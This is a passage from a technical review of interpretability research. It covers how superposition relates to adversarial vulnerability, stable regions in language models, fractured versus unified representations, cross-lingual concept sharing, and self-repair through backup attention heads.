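and p_i is feature i's share of the total activation. Four features with equal shares give F = 4, and F approaches 1 as one feature takes over. More dropout reduced F by up to half, most sharply in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature had spread over several neurons and left less room for others, although they did not observe the copies directly.

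A neuron can respond to several unrelated things even when there is no superposition. In a layer of two neurons, for example, two perpendicular features can each point diagonally. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features do not interfere.

### Random noise and chosen disturbances

Suppose 50 features each overlap with the landmark feature by 0.05, a typical overlap for random directions in a space of 400 dimensions. A disturbance raises each of the 50 by 0.1, so each changes the landmark readout by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. If the changes all have the same sign, they add up to 0.25. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is √50 × 0.005, or about 0.035.

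With a bias of −0.1, the ReLU outputs zero for nearly all random disturbances, since only about one in 430 pushes the readout above 0.1. The aligned disturbance, which is the same size and differs only in its signs, still produces an output of 0.15. Training adjusts the bias to the interference in the training data, where so many contributions rarely line up, but an attacker can choose the signs so that they do. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that the mathematics of recovering sparse signals has the same limit, since its guarantees hold with high probability under random conditions but not against an adversary.

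The attacker could use a disturbance of the same size to raise the landmark feature itself by 0.71. The network would then be right to respond, because the input would contain real evidence of a landmark. Interference is a different problem because it changes the readout without changing the landmark feature in the input.

If the attacker may do both, the limits are easy to calculate. Ignoring the bias and the ReLU, a disturbance of size ε can move the readout of feature i by at most

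ε √(Σ (W_i · W_j)²), summing over all features j, including i itself

For evenly spread directions of length 1, the sum equals the number of features per dimension. With five features per dimension, an attacker can therefore move a readout √5 (about 2.2) times as far as with no superposition, making the squared error five times as large. This fits the results of Elhage and colleagues, who attacked their toy networks with disturbances a tenth the size of an average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how far superposition accounts for such attacks in practice, because there are other good explanations.

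### Attacks on toy networks

Gorton and Lewis looked for a causal link, in both directions, between superposition and vulnerability to attack. Their toy networks stored 100 equally important features in 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks at different sparsities, which changed how many features each one packed in, and then attacked each with a small disturbance in the direction that increased its error fastest. Vulnerability rose with superposition, and the correlation was about 0.99 with the older style of attack that Elhage and colleagues had used.

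Gorton and Lewis don't explain the one clear dip, which occurred where the features formed antipodal pairs. One possible reason is that each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker can't add up many small overlaps.

Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than exaggerate it, because rarer features leave fewer ReLUs open to an attack. Their second experiment avoids part of the problem by comparing networks at the same sparsity. They trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, a form of adversarial training. These networks stored fewer features per dimension and were harder to attack. In the pair that Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, adversarial training roughly halved the average interference between features. The adversarially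 trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so vulnerability seems to depend on how the overlaps are arranged as well as how many there are.

Stevinson and colleagues worked out in advance what an attack that exploits interference should look like. Each input to their toy classifier was evidence for one class, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence in total. The network had to compress this evidence into fewer numbers than there were classes. An attack counted as successful only if the network's answer changed while the correct answer, recalculated from the altered input, did not. To move the answer from class s to class t most efficiently, the attacker should change the evidence for each class i in proportion to

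w_i · (w_t − w_s)

where w_i is the direction that stands for class i. If the directions are perpendicular, only the evidence for s and t changes. If they overlap, the attack also uses evidence for classes that have nothing to do with either.

Real attacks matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity to the ideal attack of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones). Close agreement was almost guaranteed, because the network is linear and the formula is therefore also the slope that the attacking algorithm follows. Removing the compression was more informative. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When Stevinson and colleagues forced just one class to stay perpendicular to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class.

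They also used superposition to explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. They trained pairs of networks from different random starts. When the inputs were independent, the two networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the inputs tended to occur together in a fixed pattern, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent transferred.

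### Attacks on image classifiers

Real networks are harder to study because researchers do not know their true features and cannot directly change how much superposition they have. Gorton and Lewis could therefore test only whether making a real network more robust reduces its superposition. They took ResNet18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, some normally and some to resist attacks of increasing strength, and fitted sparse autoencoders to their activations. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately when allowed the same number of active features.

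Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, because fewer overlapping features should be easier to separate. Shi and colleagues object that other differences between the networks could make their activations easier to rebuild, and that nobody has tested for them. Even if the interpretation is right, the experiment shows that robustness reduces superposition, not that superposition made the normal classifier vulnerable.

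A further measurement gives some indirect support to the idea that attacks exploit interference. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack that takes many small steps raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a simpler, single-step attack raised it only to 128. An attack that exploits interference should activate more features, but any sufficiently strange image might do the same.

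Stevinson and colleagues came closer to manipulating superposition in a real network by adding a bottleneck, a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer (a transformer that classifies images). They examined how successful attacks affected classes other than the original and the attacker's target. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also suppressed "horse" and boosted "ship". The table gives the correlation between these side effects and those predicted from the overlaps between class directions.

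| Dataset (number of classes) | Bottleneck 20% of the number of classes | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 (10) | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| TinyImageNet (200) | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The overlaps predicted the side effects well when the bottleneck was narrow and poorly when it was not. Strong weight decay can produce a similar effect without a bottleneck. It reduced the number of dimensions that a vision transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and side effects on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

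These results explain the form of the attacks better than they explain why the attacks succeed. Shi and colleagues note that the transformers' resistance to attack on CIFAR-10 was low at every bottleneck width and varied little. If overlap between classes in the last layer were the main weakness, widening the bottleneck should have helped. Features in earlier layers may still have been in superposition, but this experiment did not measure them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary.

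### What adversarial training removes

In tests on several kinds of image classifier, Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training often fails to reduce superposition, although it should always do so if superposition causes vulnerability. When the task had two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60 per cent. Wider networks were more likely to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. The gain in the deep layers disappeared when the network was only a quarter as wide.

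This result may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's for the same type of network, although the two seem to conflict. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, and Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks push a network towards fewer features. The two teams also measured different things. Both measures depend on sparse autoencoders, which can split one feature into several, and neither team could check its count against the true features of a real network. It seems clear that a network can become more robust without storing fewer features, so the total number of features is a poor guide to vulnerability.

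In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) investigated which features adversarial training removes. The toy networks had the same dimensions as Gorton and Lewis's, but 30 of the 100 features were strong and 70 were weak. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsities tested. At two of these sparsities, a normally trained network kept all 100. In this account, adversarial training removes features that an attack can easily overwrite, and superposition falls because the network has fewer features to store.

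However, the experiment's setup made this outcome very likely. By a rough calculation from how the data was generated, the attacks had a size of about 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. An attack could therefore swamp a weak feature even if no features overlapped, so training would probably favour dropping it.

### Other explanations of adversarial examples

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015 that small changes to many inputs add up, which explains the factor of √d between the worst disturbance and a typical random one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so the factor is about 55 for a classifier that adds them up with equal weight. This classifier has one feature and no superposition, yet the factor is far larger than in the example with 50 overlapping features, so a large factor is not in itself evidence of superposition. Superposition also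 predicts which inputs an attack will change, and the side effects on unrelated classes support that prediction.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that attacks exploit real patterns in the data. Some patterns in images predict the correct label but are so faint that a tiny change can reverse them. A classifier that uses them is accurate on normal images but easy to fool. For their best evidence, they altered images to fool a classifier and labelled each one with the wrong class the classifier gave it. A new network trained on these images learned to classify normal images correctly, so the alterations must have contained useful patterns.

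Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack built from interference would also activate combinations of useful circuits, and a new network could learn from those combinations. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature may be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it. These accounts can both be partly right, since one describes the data and the other describes how the network stores features. Separating them would require storing the same features with and without overlap in a real network of fixed width, which nobody has yet done. Other researchers attribute vulnerability to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or to the shape of the boundaries between classes.

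### Stable regions in language models

If small errors accumulated freely from layer to layer, a large language model would hardly work at all. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured how much a small internal change affects the output. They recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token of two prompts, giving vectors A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt but replaced A with

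A + α(B − A)

and increased α from 0 to 1 in small steps. At each step they measured how far the model's final activations had moved.

For two unrelated prompts, the output barely changed while the vector was near A or B but jumped somewhere in between. Janiak and colleagues call the areas where the output barely changes "stable regions". The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. In untrained models, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters from two families and saw similar results in several others, although Google's Gemma was an exception.

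We would expect stable regions if the network had thresholds that, like the negative bias in the toy model, remove small errors before later layers can amplify them. Other mechanisms could also produce stable regions, and the experiment did not test for superposition. Stable regions do not rule out attacks, because the path from A to B is only one direction among thousands, and the edge of the region may be much closer in another.

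Janiak and colleagues also compared prompts with similar meanings, such as two sentences about a dusty book that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". In a small model, the output changed steadily between such prompts, without a jump. They suggest that both prompts lie within one stable region. If so, small rewordings would have little effect on the output, but the evidence is thin because they tested only three such pairs, each differing in a single word. The curves also show each change as a fraction of its own total, so a steady change could still be a large one. The contrast between similar and unrelated prompts was weaker in larger models, perhaps because these models make finer distinctions.

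### From attacked images to reworded prompts

An attack on an image can adjust thousands of numbers independently and by tiny amounts, whereas a person who rewords a question replaces whole tokens and does not search for the most harmful replacement. Ordinary prompt sensitivity should therefore be closer to the random case than to the aligned one. It is not quite random, because a change such as more formal wording may shift many features together.

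The example with 50 features shows how much this could matter. If any two of the contributions have a correlation of ρ, the typical total is

0.005 × √(50 × (1 + 49ρ))

This is 0.035 when ρ is zero, as before, but 0.086 when ρ is 0.1. The interference then overcomes a bias of −0.1 about one time in eight instead of one in 430, so even a weak correlation between contributions makes the threshold unreliable.

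Training probably prevents much of this interference for common wordings. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks gave perpendicular directions to features that often occurred together, if there was room. One network had ten dimensions and 20 features, divided into two groups of ten. The features within each group always appeared together, and their directions were nearly perpendicular. A rewording that activates a familiar combination of features should therefore cause little interference. Similarly, Stevinson and colleagues argue that attacks work by activating features in combinations that natural data does not produce.

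The image experiments also suggest that ordinary changes to an input and attacks are separate problems. In the vision transformers with bottlenecks, accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions rose and fell with accuracy on clean images, while resistance to attack stayed low throughout. The attack results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of ordinary rewording, especially since they come from images rather than text.

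Interference is a more plausible cause of trouble when a prompt has an unusual format, which may activate features that were rarely active together in training. Researchers could test this on a prompt whose answer changes with its format by measuring how much of the lost logit margin comes from features unrelated to the question. If removing those features' contributions restored the original answer, interference would be the likely cause. If the features that identify the landmark had themselves become weaker, the cause would have to be something else.

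## Whether networks learn one concept several times over

In fracture, a network learns the same concept several times for use in different contexts. This is nearly the reverse of superposition. Kumar and colleagues make the strongest case that fracture happens and does harm. They hypothesize that gradient descent tends to produce fractured entangled representations. In an entangled representation, properties that should vary independently, such as an apple's size and the appearance of its stem, change together. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which contains each principle once and controls each property separately.

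### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of small networks that produce the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. Colouring each pixel according to a hidden neuron's activation there produces a picture of that neuron. This picture covers every possible input, so it shows everything the neuron does, which would be impossible for a neuron in a language model.

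One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a former website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents, and the site randomly altered the networks that generated the parents to produce the next 15. The site set no target, so a visitor who noticed a face in an abstract pattern could start breeding faces. Over many generations, visitors produced thousands of images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

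For each of these three pictures, Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one that performs exactly the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, by gradient descent on all 65,536 pixels until its picture looked identical.

In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons show an irregular patchwork, and symmetry seems to appear only at the output, after 12 layers.

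A network can draw a symmetric picture without learning each side separately. Some neurons in these networks apply the function 2e^(−x²) − 1, which equals about 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Later neurons that depend on x only through this value respond identically on both sides, so one set of weights draws both eyes. A fractured network would use one set of weights for the left eye and another for the right. The side of the picture is the context here, and each of those two sets matters in only one context.

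### Changing one weight at a time

Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time in each network and redrew the picture to see what the network could easily vary. In the evolved skull network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple network, changing one weight swung the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained networks, nearly every change broke the symmetry or distorted the picture in some meaningless way.

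The researchers tested whether the trained network might contain orderly features as directions that combine many neurons. They redrew each layer along the directions in which its activations varied most, but this made the pictures only slightly more orderly. They also changed weights along random directions, which avoids having to identify the right combination of neurons, and the distortions remained. Networks with only ReLU neurons gave similar results.

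The comparison favours the evolved networks in one respect, because the weight test partly measures a trait that their breeding selected for. Picbreeder altered networks at random in every generation, and visitors kept the results that still looked good, so a network that withstood random changes was more likely to have descendants. Gradient descent did not reward this trait.

The experiment also provides little evidence about instability, because both networks give the right colour for every input pixel. The fractured network's weakness appears only when someone changes the weights, but a user who rewords a prompt changes only the input.

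### Why the order of learning may matter

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the networks differ because they acquired their features in a different order. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before any of them resembled a skull, and a face-like pattern came next. Every later change built on a network that was already symmetric. Gradient descent instead adjusted all the weights at once to match the finished skull, and nothing in that process required symmetry to develop first.

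The same could happen in a language model, which is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. It may learn separate arithmetic shortcuts for calculus problems before its general arithmetic is good enough to reuse.

Picbreeder's algorithm may also have contributed, since it starts with tiny networks and gradually adds neurons. However, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley reported in 2011 that using this kind of algorithm to evolve Picbreeder images as fixed targets produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the absence of a target matters more than the algorithm, although a network can be needlessly large without being fractured.

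For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, including Kumar, rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models in place of human visitors. They repeated the weight test on a skull the AI models bred. Most altered pictures still resembled skulls and changed fairly smoothly, but no weight controlled a recognisable part such as the mouth. The researchers caution that this skull was cruder than the original, and that the comparison with gradient descent also changes the learning algorithm.

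### Predicted costs

Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to harm generalisation, creativity and further learning. A model that has learned a principle separately for each familiar context may have no good version of it for a new context. It may also struggle to produce useful variations, much as changes to the trained skull network spoil the skull instead of producing a different one. Further learning takes more work because a correction has to reach every version.

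The paper predicts that the damage will be worst at the frontiers of knowledge, where there are few examples to learn from. It supports these predictions with argument and examples but does not measure the damage.

### More orderly networks from gradient descent

Later work shows that gradient descent can produce more orderly picture networks under some conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) considered whether gradient descent already learns partly orderly features that redundant neurons obscure. They repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled another neuron in the same layer and retrained the rest. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons were visibly more symmetric.

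They also introduced a score, the share of weights that can each be changed slightly while an AI model still classifies the picture as, say, a skull. Removing near-duplicates scored at least 0.05 on each of the three Picbreeder images, and more with a better optimiser. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights scored zero on all three. The score peaked at a number of layers that differed between pictures, and dropped rapidly in shallower or deeper networks.

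These results suggest that duplicate neurons can hinder an orderly solution. The order may have formed during the retraining, however, so the results do not show that it existed beforehand. Do and colleagues present their work partly as a response to language models that behave differently after small edits to a prompt, but they experimented only on networks that generate images.

Two of the original researchers, Lehman and Stanley, took part in a different approach. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and rebuild the first network's activations. The first network then minimised

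L = L_task + λ L_aux

where L_task is its error on the task, L_aux is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and λ sets the balance between them. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this rewards regular neurons. It did not work from every random start, but the successful networks drew the butterfly with much more symmetric neurons, at the cost of a slightly worse butterfly body.

One of these butterfly networks had many redundant neurons that were also regular. The repetition is unsurprising, because the autoencoder in that version had to compress each neuron's entire picture into two numbers, which leaves little room for variety. A network can therefore be highly redundant without looking fractured. Having several neurons with the same symmetric pattern means having copies, which is different from having separate machinery for the left and right wings.

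Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether the method helps a network generalise. They trained small transformers on half of the 9,312 division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Such networks first memorise the training problems and only much later learn to solve the other half, which is known as grokking. With ordinary weight decay, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99 per cent accuracy on the unseen problems. Adding the best version of the new loss reduced the median to 8,000 steps.

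This partly supports the predicted harm to generalisation, but regular representations may not explain all of the gain. In some settings, an autoencoder with fixed random weights also sped up learning two- to threefold, although it had not learned which patterns were regular. Forcing the activations to vary in only a few ways may be enough to speed up learning.

### From a skull to a language model

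Fracture could cause errors in a language model that it cannot cause in the skull network, because a language model constantly receives prompts that were not in its training data, while a picture network trains on every pixel it will ever receive. Language models also have different architectures and learn from vastly more examples. Kumar and colleagues think that enough examples might lead a network to merge its separate versions of a principle, or might simply lead it to learn more versions. They propose testing this by training on two skulls, then four, then eight.

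Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. In April 2025 they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to replace the first, third, fifth and seventh items in a sequence. The model was right in all three trials when the items were numbers and wrong in all three when they were the words of a sentence. They suggest that it applied different procedures to the two cases. However, replacing words in a sentence can make it ungrammatical, and the model's errors included changing "am" to "are" to suit a new subject. A model with a single replacement procedure and a strong tendency to write grammatical sentences would fail in the same way.

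Studies of a network's internal workings offer better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. The transformer had learned many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares, whereas a person would learn one rule for the whole board. These rules show a lack of reuse, but narrow rules can still give consistent answers if each is correct where it applies.

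Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, makes the related theoretical point that models with different internal mechanisms can look identical to an observer, so we would have to intervene inside the models to tell them apart.

### Concept directions in vision models

Researchers can look for duplicate concepts more directly by checking whether a model represents the same change in the same way across different kinds of input. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) ran this check on 46 vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a vector. They tested ten changes, including the change from two to three in handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and patterns of dots.

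Within each image type, they matched every image of a two with a similar image of a three and subtracted one vector from the other. The average of these differences is the direction for "two to three" in that image type. They then measured how well this direction fitted the differences in another type:

DC(S, S′) = (1/n) Σ cos(Δ_t, v_S), summing over the n matched pairs in S′

Here v_S is the direction found in type S, and Δ_t is the difference between the vectors in pair t of type S′. When comparing pairs within a single type, they left each pair out of the average before testing it.

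A direction counted as shared if its score was significantly higher than the score for randomly chosen pairs of images. With m image types there are m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different types, and the fragmentation score is

Frag = (number of these pairs without a significant score) / (m(m − 1))

where significance requires a p-value below 0.05/m², to allow for the many tests. With four image types there are 12 pairs. In a vision transformer trained on labelled images, 8 of the 12 were not significant for "two to three", giving a fragmentation score of 0.67. A version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scored zero.

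The table gives the percentage of tests, over all 46 models, in which the direction was significant.

| Change | Within one image type | Between two image types |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Ancient to modern | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Bright to dark | 99.5% | 77.2% |
| Ripe to unripe | 100.0% | 68.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
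| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Cooked to raw | 97.8% | 44.7% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |

Sonthalia and colleagues use the term "fragmented linearity" for cases where a concept has a clear direction within each image type but not across them. They point out that some concepts look similar across image types. A horse has much the same outline in a photograph and a sketch, but three raised fingers look nothing like a handwritten 3.

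Fragmentation scores partly depend on how much data the researchers had. For each image type and value, they used 30 images for dryness, 100 for counting and about 151 for animals and objects. Smaller samples make a weak shared direction harder to detect, so the gap between "dry to wet" and "dog to horse" may be exaggerated.

However, a model can score zero without having one common direction. CLIP's scores for "two to three" were 0.51 to 0.74 within an image type but only 0.08 to 0.29 between types. If the directions for dots and spheres were identical, the score between them would be about as high as the score within each. It was about 0.4 times as high, which by a rough calculation puts the two directions about 66 degrees apart, so they are related but far from identical.

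Models with clearer directions within each image type also had more similar directions across image types. The rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.89 across the ten changes. Sonthalia and colleagues see a trend towards more abstract concepts in recent models but do not claim that one kind of structure causes the other. Some correlation would arise even if the angles between the directions were the same in every model, because less noise in the individual differences raises both scores.

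These measurements also do not show how a model uses the directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats whether a linear method can read a feature from a layer as a separate question from whether the model relies on that feature to produce its output. Sonthalia and colleagues examined only the encoders' final vectors, so two separate directions for "three" could come from separate counting mechanisms, or from one mechanism whose result is mixed with information about the image type.

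### Shared concepts in language models

Language models seem to share many concepts across languages instead of learning them anew for each. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while language-specific features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model gave a word for "cold" in the appropriate language, which shows that it used the shared features. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model did.

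In 2024, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues proposed a more general version of this idea, the semantic hub hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the middle layers of a language model give inputs with the same meaning similar representations, whether the inputs are in English, Chinese or computer code, and the later layers convert the result back into the required form. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) cites research consistent with this, which found that neurons specific to one language are concentrated in the first and last layers.

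Wilam compared Python and Rust in two code models of about 7 billion parameters. For each construct, such as a loop, he gave the model many prompts that contained it and varied everything else, then recorded which neurons were active on all of them. Of seven constructs that exist in both languages, six shared neurons across the languages in Qwen2.5-Coder, and all seven did in DeepSeek-Coder. DeepSeek-Coder shared nearly twice as many neurons as Qwen2.5-Coder, so the amount of sharing depends on the model as well as on the languages. However, for some constructs almost every neuron in Qwen's late layers counted as active, so some of the overlap there could be accidental.

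A concept can also change with its context without being fractured. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and into sentences that drew attention to aspects such as feelings or typical situations. They measured how far and in which direction each word's vector moved. The vectors all moved differently, and the most common direction accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation. But the movements followed a pattern. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, and abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones.

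The pattern was similar across the 23 language models in the study. Hu and colleagues used which words moved alike in one model to predict how other words moved in a different model, and did better than chance. This agreement shows that a concept's vector can differ between contexts in an orderly way, which could happen if the model combined a single representation with information from the context. It does not prove that each model stores a concept once, because two models could have learned the same duplicates.

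Given this evidence, language models probably do not routinely learn everyday concepts separately for each language. The evidence is less informative about skills such as addition, because a model could have one concept of a number and several procedures that use it. A model that shares a concept between translations also may not share it across different subjects or unusual formats, where training examples are rarer.

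### When the context chooses between duplicates

Suppose a language model has learned about landmarks twice, once from travel guides and once from history books. Asked where the Colosseum is, the travel route gives a margin of +2 for "Rome" over "Paris", while the poorer history route gives −1. The context gives a weight of g to the travel route and 1 − g to the history route, so the total margin is

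m = 2g − (1 − g) = 3g − 1

When g is 0.4, the margin is 0.2 and the model answers "Rome". A slightly more scholarly wording that reduces g to 0.3 changes the margin to −0.1, and the answer becomes "Paris" because g has fallen below the threshold of one third.

If the history route also favours "Rome", with a margin of +1, the total is 1 + g, which stays between 1 and 2 however the context divides the weight. The model is just as fractured as before, but switching between the routes can no longer flip the answer on its own. It can still make the answer more vulnerable to other disturbances. For example, a disturbance of −1.5 would flip the answer when g is 0.2 but not when g is 0.8.

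For two routes with margins a and b, the total is b + g(a − b), so a change in g affects the total in proportion to the difference between the margins. Lowering g by 0.1 reduces the total by 0.3 when the margins are +2 and −1, but by only 0.1 when they are +2 and +1. Removing one of two disagreeing routes makes the answer independent of g, but it helps only if the better route remains. With only the history route, the model would consistently answer "Paris".

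In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Kumar and colleagues note that this routing could keep different functions apart or could force several experts to learn the same principle separately. If rewording a question sent it to different experts, the answer might change, but only if those experts disagreed.

A researcher could test any model for such switching with a form of activation patching from *Beyond Language* (2026). This method replaces the model's state at the last token with the state from a prompt that expresses the same concept in a different form, then counts how many of the ten most likely next tokens stay the same. If two wordings led to different answers, and swapping their states at some layer also swapped the answers, the difference would have arisen by that layer. The researcher would still need to patch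 individual components to find out whether separate routes had produced the difference.

Better training can hide fracture without removing it. Suppose two duplicates are each right with probability p, their errors are independent, and a rewording switches the model completely from one to the other. The answer then changes between right and wrong with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 42 per cent if each duplicate is right 70 per cent of the time, as it might be on an obscure topic, but about 2 per cent if each is right 99 per cent of the time. GPT-4 may therefore have succeeded on the sums that GPT-3 failed because its adding mechanisms had merged, or just because each had become reliable.

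## How the rest of a network responds when a part is removed

When part of a network is ablated, other components can change what they do on the same prompt and make up for some of what was removed. This is called self-repair. How well it supports the claim that redundancy keeps a network's output steady depends largely on what those components were doing before the ablation. A backup component that becomes active only after the ablation can produce the same measurements as a component that had been suppressing the answer and now suppresses it less.

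### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time, and that name's logit was higher than the wrong name's by an average of 3.56.

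The researchers attributed most of this performance to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that information to steer three "name mover" heads away from "John", so the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Two "negative name movers" instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's loss when its prediction is wrong.

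Removing all three name movers reduced the margin by only 5 per cent, because other heads then supplied the name. Wang and colleagues identified the eight with the most direct influence and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mainly copied "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. The backups are therefore closer to degenerate parts than to duplicates.

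Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, the random switching-off of neurons during training.

### The Hydra effect

Networks can compensate for a removed part even when they were trained without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts asking for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output from a different prompt and let all later layers respond to the change.

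For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since removing a layer also disrupts the layers that depend on it. McGrath and colleagues examined two examples closely and found that removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The response was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit.

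Part of the response did not replace anything, though. Late MLP layers in this model tend to lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less once the removed layer had stopped promoting that answer. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tiny network whose output is

y = x + f(x, u)

where u is the input and x normally equals u. An experimenter sets x to zero and finds that y has not changed. One possibility is erasure, with f = −x. The output is then always zero, and x never had any net effect. The other is true self-repair, where f is zero as long as x equals u but becomes u when x fails. Only the second network has a spare. The Chinchilla model showed a mixture. At layer 23 of 32, where the response tracked the loss most closely, almost all of it came from weaker erasure.

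McGrath and colleagues found the effect puzzling because a model never loses a layer in normal use, so a backup would waste parameters. They conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can compensate for the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to several model families and found that repair is partial and noisy. They traced some of it to normalisation. A model divides its final residual stream by its overall size, so removing a large contribution shrinks the divisor and enlarges everything that remains. Another part came from a small number of MLP neurons that counteract a particular head's output, and do so less when the head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism.

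### Finding backups by removing two things at once

Experiments that remove one head at a time easily miss backups, because the name movers and the backups cover for each other. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore measure each head twice. For a chosen set S of primary heads and a candidate head u, the score is

score(u) = (effect of removing u after S is gone) − (effect of removing u while S is in place)

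A backup scores high because it matters much more once S is gone. A head that matters equally with and without S scores zero, however important it is. The effect is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by each token's original probability, so changes to improbable tokens count for little. The method does not require the right answer to the prompt.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small. They removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads, eight of which were the known backups. They scored each ranking by the chance that it placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their method scored 0.94, compared with 0.60 for removing single heads and 0.67 for the best method that uses only the intact model. However, some non-backups ranked near the top of the list, so average precision, which rewards putting the backups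 first and has a maximum of 1, was 0.56.

The result also depended on which heads they removed. They found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the output about as much as removing the name movers. With these sets, the ranking score dropped to about 0.40. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general. Freezing the backups at their original outputs while removing the name movers lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so the change in their output accounts for part of the repair.

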